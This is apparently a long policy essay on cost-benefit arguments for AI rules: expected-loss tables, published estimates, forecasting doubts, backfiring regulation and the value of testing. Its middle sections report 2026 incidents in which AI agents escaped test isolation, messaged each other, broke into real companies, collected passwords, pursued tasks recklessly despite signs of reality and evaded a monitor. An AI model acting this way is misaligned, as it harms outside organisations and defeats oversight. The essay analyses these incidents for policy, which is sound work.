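Both people would accept the reporting rule even if it cost forty times as much. They disagree about the pause, which by the first person's estimate costs more than twice what it is worth.

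No one could pay the $44 trillion, which is more than the United States produces in a year. People's spending on small risks is a poor guide to what they would give up to avoid large ones. But the second person would still accept the pause if it were worth only a tenth of the $44 trillion.

Other values of L are possible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) values the loss from human extinction at $487 trillion to $600 trillion, using either the world's total wealth or a figure of only $50,000 per life. Using the midpoint, which is about an eighth of the L in the table, would not change either person's choices. But if L counts all 8 billion people at $13 million each, the pause is worth about $10 trillion even at a probability of 0.1%, and the first person would reject it only if it cost the whole world more than that.

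The value of r is harder to defend because nobody has measured how much of the risk a reporting rule would remove. For someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1%, a $1 billion rule must remove at least 1/4,400 of the risk to be worth its cost. A rule that produces reports nobody reads would not meet even this seemingly low threshold.

### Two published estimates

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) compares AI risk with Covid-19 in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

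His model calculates how much of its income a society should give up to lower a one-time risk of extinction. In the baseline, the risk is 1% and arrives after ten years. Unlimited spending could remove only half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter. He also places no value on future generations. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the figure falls to 8.3%. If the society also values one future generation the size of the present one, the figure rises to 29.5%.

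Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, drawing the risk from anywhere between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. But it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. Optimal spending is also zero if the risk is 0.1% and his other baseline assumptions are unchanged.

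These spending figures look too high even on Jones's own assumptions. In his model, the remaining life of an average American when the risk arrives is worth about 120 years of consumption. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP removes 0.25 percentage points of risk, which is worth only 0.3 years of GDP. The recommended programme would cost about 1.6 years of GDP over the decade, for a risk reduction worth about 0.4 years of GDP. The model appears to count spending in ten-year units and the value of life in single years. With consistent units, the best amount to spend in the baseline would be zero.

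That would weaken the case for spending on such a scale much more than the case for a cheap rule. Jones assumes that safety is so expensive that $1 billion removes only about a thousandth of 1% of the risk, while the reporting rule in the table removes 1% of it. His starting point, that people would give up more than a year's income to avoid a 1% chance of death, does not depend on the model. Gilson (2026) describes Jones as no "doomer" and reports his view that a 1% probability is enough to justify economically large action.

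In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley used the cost-benefit test that US agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They applied it to a set of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, which they expected to cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They assumed that the measures would lower the probability of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and defined such a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

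The world will have fewer than 9 billion people over that decade, so each American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least five in nine. Lowering the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points therefore saves at least 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation. The Department of Transportation's main value of a life for 2021 was $11.8 million, but Shulman and Thornley used the bottom of its range, $7 million, which gives a benefit of $1.27 trillion. They then assumed that the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting the benefit by 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost. Americans alive today would receive about 80% of that, or $517 billion, so the benefits exceed the cost even without counting anyone born later.

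With assumptions they considered more realistic, including a reduction of 0.5 points, the benefits come to more than twenty times the cost.

Shulman and Thornley deliberately left future generations out of their argument. Longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's distant future, often argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent vast numbers of future lives. Shulman and Thornley objected that this reasoning would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would reject such sacrifices. They expected a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis to reduce existential risk almost as much as a longtermist one, because the most effective measures are also good value for the present generation.

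Shulman and Thornley's estimate of the total danger includes a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI within a century, taken from the philosopher Toby Ord. A doubter can reject that estimate, because the calculation needs only the 0.1-point reduction in risk across all three dangers. Shulman and Thornley supported the 0.1-point figure mainly by calling it a low bar. They put AI's share of the cost at no more than $10 billion. On their most cautious assumptions, that spending pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. To justify it, someone who puts the decade's risk from AI at 0.1% would have to believe that $10 billion of research and governance could remove about 1.5% of that risk.

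### Whether anyone can know the probability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the first term of the calculation, the probability of catastrophe. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* cites the lack of past cases and of an accepted theory, and also the wide disagreement among forecasters. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on a chart of the results.

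A good track record does not show who is right about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event they predict. One reports it honestly, while the other never goes below 1% and so overstates a one-in-a-million danger ten thousandfold. Their forecasts differ only for events with a probability below 1%, so telling them apart with 95% confidence would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring method and around a trillion under another. The first method also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who forecasts 0% for something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to choose a high number.

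They also object on political grounds that a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a forecaster's hunch doesn't provide one. They worry, too, that officials who take a probability estimate seriously could be led to drastic measures such as stopping AI development, because even a 1% risk seems to call for them when billions of lives are at stake.

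This objection weakens the case for the pause much more than the case for the reporting rule. In the table, the pause is justified only if the probability of catastrophe is above about 0.23%. The median superforecaster's estimate is just above that threshold, and an estimate of 0.1% is below it. The figures are too imprecise to support a decision that depends on so small a difference. The reporting rule is justified at any probability above 1 in 44,000, so people can support it without choosing between 0.38%, 3% and 12%, as long as they think the true figure is probably not below that threshold.

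Lina Khan described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor remarked in passing that this was about a thousand times too high for the label, which implies an optimistic estimate of about 0.015%. Even at that probability, the reporting rule is worth more than $6 billion and the pause only about $66 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept 0.015% as an estimate of the real risk, but someone who did could still favour a cheap rule.

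Their test is stricter: a policy should fit a range of risk estimates and be "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". In the terms used here, B alone must exceed C when p is close to zero. They think several kinds of rule pass. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from May 2026, they name transparency and auditing as areas of agreement with people who consider AI an abnormal technology. They want a higher bar for precautionary restrictions, especially those that burden companies for what malicious users might do or that bypass the normal democratic process. They therefore support many of the same rules as someone who relies on the expected-cost argument, without relying on it themselves.

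*Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that "we ought to dismiss long-range forecasts with low confidence scores". But rejecting a high forecast does not justify planning for zero risk. Uncertainty about the forecasts also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. They may be right, but if the size of the risk is so uncertain, it is also hard to know how a restriction would change it.

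### When tiny probabilities justify anything

A second objection is that if L is large enough, the product of p and L will be huge even when p is almost zero. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates this with a dialogue between the philosopher Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his weapon. The mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward later. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but the mugger can always promise enough extra happy days of life to outweigh the doubt.

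The flaw in Pascal's reasoning is hard to identify. Beckstead and Thomas showed in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of how to value risky prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. Reckless theories recommend giving up something certain, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous gain. Timid theories allow people to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The remaining theories deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Francis's *Summary* of the paper gives everyday examples of the first two. Running out of toilet paper for fear of being hit by a car on the way to the shops would be timid, and borrowing £20,000 from a loan shark because a lottery ticket might win would be reckless.

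Deciding on a reporting rule doesn't require solving this paradox, because the probabilities involved are not that small. Lewis (2023), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, points out that people routinely insure against or try to prevent risks of one in a million. He contrasts these with a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of affecting 10⁴⁰ lives, where multiplying the probability by the stakes is no longer a sensible guide. Kokotajlo (2018), who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* that any principle that rules out the usual projects for protecting the long-term future tends also to rule out seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. But he called it naive to put preventing extinction above everything else even at odds of one in a quadrillion.

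*Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* (2026) argues that a high chance of doom does not answer the objection, because what matters is the chance of making a difference. For a rule, that chance is p × r. In the table, the reporting rule has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe for the person who puts p at 0.1%, and a 1 in 1,000 chance for the person who puts it at 10%. If the rule costs $1 billion, it breaks even at a chance of about 1 in 4.4 million, which is somewhat smaller than the risks Lewis describes but far larger than one in a quadrillion.

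Counting only people alive today also limits what the argument can justify. With L fixed at $4.4 quadrillion, a policy with a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of preventing the catastrophe is worth less than a hundredth of a cent. The mugger's method works only if he can keep raising the stakes, and an advocate can do that by counting all the people who might ever live. Shulman and Thornley's narrower calculation is therefore safer for a government to use than the longtermist one, even for officials who care a good deal about the distant future.

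Anyone can invent a catastrophe, assign it a probability of 0.1% and ask for $1 billion to prevent it, and a thousand such requests would cost $1 trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor note that governments don't worry much about an alien invasion. Advocates of AI rules therefore have to show that there is more evidence for the danger they describe than for an invented one. The agents' escape from a test environment in July 2026 is such evidence, but it doesn't establish whether the chance of extinction is 0.1% or 10%.

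### Rules that make things worse

Everything so far assumes that r is positive. If a rule increases the risk by 1% instead of reducing it, the signs in the table reverse. The person who puts the risk at 0.1% loses $44 billion and the person who puts it at 10% loses $4.4 trillion, so believers have more reason than doubters to worry about rules that backfire.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use a theoretical model to show how a weak safety rule can backfire. One company makes a general-purpose AI system and chooses how much to invest in its safety. A second company adapts the system for a particular use and can add more safety. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. If the government imposes a weak safety minimum on the second company alone, the first can stop investing because it knows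 the second will have to reach the minimum anyway.

A small example with the same kind of cost function shows how this lowers safety. Suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 4, which the two companies split equally, and each company pays the square of the number of units it adds. Without a rule, each adds one unit, so the product has two units and each company makes a profit of 3 (4 in revenue minus 1 in costs). Now suppose a rule requires the second company to deliver a product with at least 1.8 units. If the first company adds nothing, the second has to supply all 1.8, and the first earns 3.6 at no cost. That is more than its earlier profit of 3, so it adds nothing and safety falls from 2 units to 1.8. If the government instead requires one unit from the first company and 2.2 in the finished product, safety rises to 2.2 and the companies' combined profit rises from 6 to 6.36, which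 they can share so that both gain.

Laufer and colleagues found that the backfiring effect holds across a wide range of settings, and that well-placed rules on both companies can improve safety and leave both better off. This poses a problem for Andrew Ng's view that governments should regulate applications and leave the makers of general models alone, at least where the rules on applications are weak. But Laufer and colleagues' model describes ordinary product safety. Its result depends on customers rewarding safety, and they may not pay extra to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people.

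In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policies to keep powerful AI in a few hands could backfire in a different way, by making catastrophe more likely. If thousands of products depend on the same model, an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit them all, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer researchers outside the leading companies would also have the access they need to study safety. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that it is uncertain whether AI policies will help or harm, and by how much.

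The argument can hold even when it is unclear whether a rule would lower or raise the risk, because r can be an average. If a rule has a 60% chance of removing 2% of the risk and a 40% chance of adding 1%, the expected reduction is 0.8%, and the reporting rule in the table would still pass easily. The average is much harder to defend for a policy that concentrates AI in a few companies, because the harm may be as large as the benefit. A reporting rule has less potential for harm, although badly designed penalties could discourage companies from looking for problems they would have to report.

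### Which doubters it persuades

The argument is most persuasive to people who think the extreme forecasts are far too high but will not call the risk negligible. It applies even to someone who rules out extinction but sees a 1% chance that AI will cause a disaster that kills a million Americans. The loss, L, is then $13 trillion, and a rule that removes 1% of the risk is worth $1.3 billion. Gary Marcus could accept that reasoning without changing his mind about extinction, though he has never put his case this way.

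The argument is less persuasive to doubters who think the rule would cost much more than supporters admit. If a reporting rule drove out open-source developers and cost the economy $100 billion, the person who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% would reject it, while the person who puts it at 10% would still want it. Ng and Yann LeCun both fear costs of this kind, so lower compliance costs for small developers might persuade them more than another estimate of the danger.

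The argument also cannot persuade anyone who puts the probability of catastrophe at zero, as LeCun seems to, because zero times $4.4 quadrillion is still zero. To support the rule, he would have to think that its benefits in reducing other harms justified its cost.

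## How one rule can serve people who fear different harms

Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is impossible can still support a rule because it reduces harm that AI already causes. If the rule also makes a catastrophe less likely, people who fear one can support it for that reason, and neither group has to persuade the other.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) defines risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence. People who argue about extinction disagree mostly about the threat. Some fear a careless company, others a criminal or an AI system that nobody can control. All of these could do damage through the same badly protected server, and because the formula multiplies its terms, a rule that halves that vulnerability halves the risk from each of them. The argument fails when the threats exploit different weaknesses, so it works much better for computer break-ins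 than for harm to children.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It had tried to cut the test machines off from the internet, and had left out some of the safeguards used in its public products. The agents, separate running copies of the models, found ways to leave messages for one another and to get online. Many were working on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and they looked elsewhere for ways to pass. They broke into Hugging Face and part of OpenAI's own research network. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company admitted its involvement two days later. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot".

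Fortune (2026) reported that the admission led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. An outside company had built the tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet, although Claude's instructions said it had no internet access. On 5 August, Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes that incident to a configuration error too. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case, from January. Google then confirmed that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies in May. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said that Gemini did no damage and stopped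 when it determined that the companies were real.

### Security failures or early signs of lost control

Many security specialists blamed the companies more than the models. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) quotes Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, who called the OpenAI case "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, said that basic engineering could have prevented it. In Khlaaf's view, talk of autonomous models lets OpenAI both escape responsibility and advertise its product. Ross McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, argued that security fundamentals some thirty years old still determine how such incidents turn out.

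Others saw the attack as a warning about what more capable systems will do. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against extinction risk, renewed his call for an international ban on superintelligence. Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, described the attack as a turning point. Jacob Coxon said incidents like this one had helped persuade him to speak out, according to Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. Even *Hugging Face hack shows why we shouldn't trust AI*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece that refers to "AI doomers", conceded that they had a point about oversight.

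Klonick, a law professor, concluded that the models escaped because someone had left the door open. That describes the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases well, but it is less accurate for OpenAI, whose agents got out by exploiting previously unknown software flaws.

Having access also doesn't explain why the models used it. Anthropic at first called its incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, but changed its assessment in September. It found that the models had discounted evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Its researchers reran parts of the worst case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, with clearer signs that the environment was real. The model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Google does not regard the Gemini incidents as misalignment, but Anthropic had made a similar judgment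 before it studied its own incidents more closely.

The evidence for lost control has limits too. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercises, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide anything. The OpenAI case is more worrying because some agents set their own tasks aside to collect passwords and gain access for the group, though others refused to take part.

Security specialists also differ about how much their own methods can achieve. Artem Dinaburg of Trail of Bits told Hall that alignment looks much harder than security work, so better security may be a more attainable first step. Existing defences were developed against human attackers, who have to sleep, and Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, warned that a large enough group of motivated agents will eventually find a way in.

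The two readings lead to different remedies. Klonick thinks fear of an over-powerful machine steers legislators towards kill switches, even though the incident revealed a company that had disabled its own safeguards and answered to no outside authority. She recommends mandatory incident reporting, independent audits, liability for harm to outsiders and security standards for internal tests. She argues that none of these requires anyone to "believe the models are about to go rogue", only to believe that companies cut corners.

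People who do fear rogue models can make the same case. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute asked readers of The National (2026) to imagine a chemical company whose product ate through its container and spilled into the neighbourhood. He said people would demand accountability rather than marvel at the chemistry. His organisation campaigns against extinction risk, but the comparison works just as well for someone who thinks extinction is impossible.

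### What four measures would do

The table shows how four of the measures that both sides support could reduce a present harm and a feared one.

| Measure | What outsiders learn or check | Who acts on it | Present harm | Feared catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Break-ins and other failures, including those in internal tests | Victims, other developers, regulators | Intrusions that victims have not noticed | A serious escape after nobody recognised the minor ones |
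| Independent audit | Test conditions, safeguards and model behaviour | The developer, or a regulator that can order changes | Careless tests that damage other companies | Continued development of a model that evades control |
| Whistleblower protection | Dangers that staff see and managers ignore or hide | Regulators, legislators, courts | Concealed safety failures | Secret loss of control or secret self-improvement |
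| Security requirements | Isolation, access controls and monitoring | Developers' security staff, inspectors | Break-ins and theft of data | An AI system that escapes, or a stolen model in dangerous hands |

Incident reporting helps victims first. Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure had not noticed that Claude had broken in. A company that is unaware of a break-in cannot fix the security flaw or warn its customers until someone tells it. Other victims want details that the whole industry can use. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release its findings for others to study.

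For people who fear a catastrophe, reports matter mainly because a series of them can reveal a trend. In late July, Toner called the Hugging Face attack the first that an AI had conceived, designed and executed. Within two months the public knew that models from Anthropic and Google had broken into real companies between January and May. Those models had instructions to attack a fictional target, so Toner's claim may still hold, but no outsider could have checked it in July. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) emphasises that Google had kept its incidents quiet for months. But Google made sure the three companies knew, so it was mostly other developers who went without a warning.

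A duty to report doesn't cover incidents that nobody has found. Anthropic discovered its January case only in August, and then searched about 481 million records for others. A useful rule might therefore also require developers to look for incidents, without discouraging voluntary reporting, a risk Laseter warns about in UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026).

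Anthropic found the January case while collecting files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, before METR's investigation had started. Anthropic agreed to give METR at least eight weeks, access to records beyond the incidents, and permission to hear confidential information from staff. OpenAI had allowed a shorter visit. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days on OpenAI's premises and states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions other than what the report notes.

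One investigation can answer questions from both sides. METR thinks investigators should establish which safeguards were active, which Klonick would want to know. METR also thinks they should find out whether agents deceived people or would have done something worse in other circumstances, which matters more to those who fear loss of control. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could let investigators publish basic facts sooner.

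Both companies agreed to these investigations voluntarily. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who is suing several AI companies, calls fears of a malevolent machine the "Skynet fallacy". In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) argues that an AI investigator would have little influence without a regulator that writes and enforces safety rules. American aviation has a separate agency for each role, one to investigate crashes and one to regulate safety.

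These incidents offer weaker support for whistleblower protection. A team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not know how significant the team's observations were. OpenAI's account describes a failure to pass on a warning and does not suggest that anyone silenced the team. Legal protection would have helped only if an employee had understood the danger and believed that the company was ignoring it.

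Whistleblower protection could matter more where a company has something to hide. An auditor may not know to ask about a secret project in which AI systems improve their successors, but the people working on it would know. The same protection would cover an engineer who reports that a company is running dangerous tests without basic precautions. Coxon left Anthropic before his shares had vested. An employee with specific evidence should be able to take it to a regulator without giving up a job or a large sum of money.

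Security requirements have the most direct supporting evidence. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure, and found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with public ChatGPT's instructions and software setup. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards and containment requirements, and warned that a future model could compromise infrastructure or financial systems, dangers that don't depend on superintelligence.

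But isolation cannot help when testers need a model to be online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude internet access and the model then took unauthorised actions. Monitoring can also fail. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Someone who sees a security problem and someone who expects models to outgrow their controls can both support the same requirement today, though the first will see this failure as a fault to fix and the second as a reason to think the rule will work only for a while.

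### The open letter on cyberdefence

In late August 2026, more than 100 organisations signed an open letter calling for a worldwide effort against AI-enabled attacks (Crellin, 2026, *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*). TechInformed later counted more than 150 signatories, including Microsoft, major banks and Hugging Face.

OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* warns that attacks will become far more widespread within months and that hospitals and water treatment plants are at risk. Its signatories want governments to coordinate their defences internationally, share threat intelligence and pay for protection where essential services cannot afford it. They do not mention extinction or loss of control. Anthropic, where Hubinger and others fear extinction, could therefore sign alongside Trail of Bits, whose specialists treat the recent incidents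 as security failures.

The letter shows broad support for resilience, but much less for regulation. The companies that signed it call on one another to share good practice, test defences and fund the organisations that need help, but they don't ask governments to require anything of AI developers. A company can therefore sign the letter and still oppose all four measures in the table. Many signatories also sell the products they want others to adopt. Klonick had already noticed that OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face break-in partly by bringing the victim into its own programme for defensive AI. This doesn't make the advice wrong, since a hospital with unpatched software needs help whoever profits from it.

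### Where the overlap fails

In 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had become deeply attached to one of the company's companion chatbots. This kind of harm does not require an AI to escape human control or be unusually intelligent. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that people may give a human-like chatbot emotional importance or authority that it does not deserve. The review argues that making users more aware is not enough, because a product's design contributes to this.

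A child-safety law might require age checks, restrict romantic conversations and make a chatbot direct suicidal users to help. These rules would not have affected the model that drove the attack on Hugging Face, because it was an internal research model with no public users. Conversely, a company can isolate its test machines perfectly and still run a chatbot that encourages a lonely teenager to depend on it. Testing whether a model can break into computers does not measure that danger, and a small companion service may fall below a frontier law's thresholds for coverage.

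Rules about bias have the same limitation. An inspector auditing a hiring tool might compare how often it rejects equally qualified men and women, but the result would not show whether the underlying model would ignore a restriction during a security test. In terms of the formula, a child's trust, an employer's reliance on a score and a badly isolated server are different vulnerabilities that need separate remedies.

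Some measures cover a wider range of harms than others. Whistleblower protection can cover any serious danger that an employee discovers, from a sexualised children's chatbot to an escaped AI agent. Incident reporting can cover both if the law defines an incident broadly, although a cybersecurity agency would be the wrong place to send reports of self-harm. An audit could examine both only if it used different specialists for each. Security requirements do little about harms like the chatbot's, beyond protecting users' data. Someone who doubts extreme forecasts and cares mainly about children or discrimination therefore has a strong reason to support some frontier rules and little reason to put political effort into others.

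### Whether fear of extinction crowds out present harms

When two harms need different remedies, attention to one could come at the expense of the other. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial told readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big bang, low bar* quotes its claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), this objection holds only if talk of extinction causes some effect, such as more investment in AI, and that effect then draws effort away from present harms. It is doubtful that such talk caused the investment, because the success of ChatGPT could have caused both the spending and the fear. The paper takes more seriously the claim that executives who resist regulation and advocate self-regulation could distract from present harms.

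Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a version of the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States. Participants read five news items about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read nothing. All then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were or how much they would matter.

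The items about existential risks raised participants' belief that AI could cause such a disaster, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants still thought more likely than existential ones. In the first experiment, belief that AI could cause immediate harms rose slightly.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be due to chance. Its published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of roughly 0.2 points to a rise of roughly 0.4, so a large distraction effect is unlikely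 in that sample.

This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, but it is weaker evidence about governments. Participants could rate every danger highly, while legislatures have limited time and research agencies have limited budgets. The researchers also measured opinions after people read a few headlines in 2024, not after years of lobbying. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible, but it leaves open the effect on funding and regulation.

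Campaigners who want action on extinction risk might win more support by talking about the harms that doubters already care about. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for groups that promote public engagement with AI, found that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting mobilisation, but that concern rose when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health.

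Klonick worries that frightening stories crowd out the right remedies. Within two days of OpenAI's admission, two members of Congress had introduced a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require the ability to shut systems down, but it would also require developers to report safety incidents, which is the first item on Klonick's own list. Fear of rogue AI therefore led to a proposal that includes an ordinary safety measure. Klonick could still object that a poor rule is hard to remove once everyone has adapted to it. Her example is the cookie notice, which websites still display although it does relatively little for privacy.

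## Why uncertainty leads both sides to ask for testing and disclosure

People who doubt extreme AI risk forecasts and people who believe them can both want AI systems tested, each side expecting the results to prove the other wrong. A test is worth paying for if its result could change what somebody does. Decision theorists define the value of information as the most a person should pay for the test, which depends on how likely the person is to make a mistake without it and how serious the mistake would be.

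### What a test is worth

Suppose a government is considering a strict regime for AI developers that would cost $200 billion. The regime would prevent a loss of $2 trillion if AI is dangerous and achieve nothing if it is not. Judged by expected cost, it is worth imposing only if the probability of danger exceeds 10%, because a 10% chance of losing $2 trillion is an expected loss of $200 billion. A doubter who puts the probability at 2% would not impose the regime, while a believer who puts it at 60% would.

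Now suppose that a perfect test could show whether AI is dangerous before the government decides whether to act. The doubter, who would otherwise wait, sees a 2% chance that the test would reveal a danger. The government could then spend $200 billion to avoid losing $2 trillion, saving $1.8 trillion, so the test is worth 2% of that, or $36 billion, to the doubter. The believer, who would otherwise act, sees a 40% chance that the test would show AI to be safe and spare the government the $200 billion, so the test is worth $80 billion to the believer.

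| Probability that AI is dangerous | Choice without a test | Value of a perfect test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No regime | $0 |
| 2% | No regime | $36 billion |
| 10% | Undecided | $180 billion |
| 60% | Regime | $80 billion |
| 100% | Regime | $0 |

Both sides would fund a testing body that cost $5 billion, and so would anyone whose probability estimate is between about 0.3% and 97.5%. Testing has no value to someone who is certain either way, because they would ignore the result.

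If uncertainty leads people to ask for testing, those who are certain should be less likely to join them. Yann LeCun says he is not worried about extinction, so he has little reason to want a test for that danger. Campaigners who are sure that superintelligence would kill everyone would rather put the money towards a ban. But someone who rules out extinction may still be unsure about other dangers, and want to know whether a new model can break into a hospital's computers.

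### Tests that make mistakes

No real test is perfect. Suppose one detects 80% of real dangers and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when there is no danger. After an alarm, the doubter's probability rises from 2% to 14%. That is above the 10% at which the regime becomes worthwhile, so the doubter would accept it. After a clean result, the believer's probability falls from 60% to 25%, which is still above 10%, so the believer would keep the regime. The test is therefore worth about $9 billion to the doubter and nothing to the believer.

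If the same test detected 95% of real dangers, a clean result would lower the believer's estimate of the risk to about 8%, low enough to drop the regime. The test would then be worth about $15 billion to the doubter and $18 billion to the believer. The believer therefore needs a test that rarely misses a danger, while the doubter needs one that rarely raises a false alarm.

The two sides may also disagree about how often the test errs. A doubter who thought the false alarm rate was 20% would put the chance of danger at only about 9% after an alarm and would still refuse the regime. The two sides could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same alarm.

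### Measuring the speed of AI research at Anthropic

Evidence about whether AI is speeding up AI research could change minds on both sides. Many believers base their forecasts on recursive self-improvement, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that its success would count against their thesis. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to find out how much AI had sped up this research at one company.

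METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. Its team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal records on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

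The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. In METR's main analysis, the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, but other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

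METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI but called this estimate subjective and very uncertain. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed. In informal polls, they said the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that this measures something different, because an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and ten quick experiments may yield nothing worth keeping.

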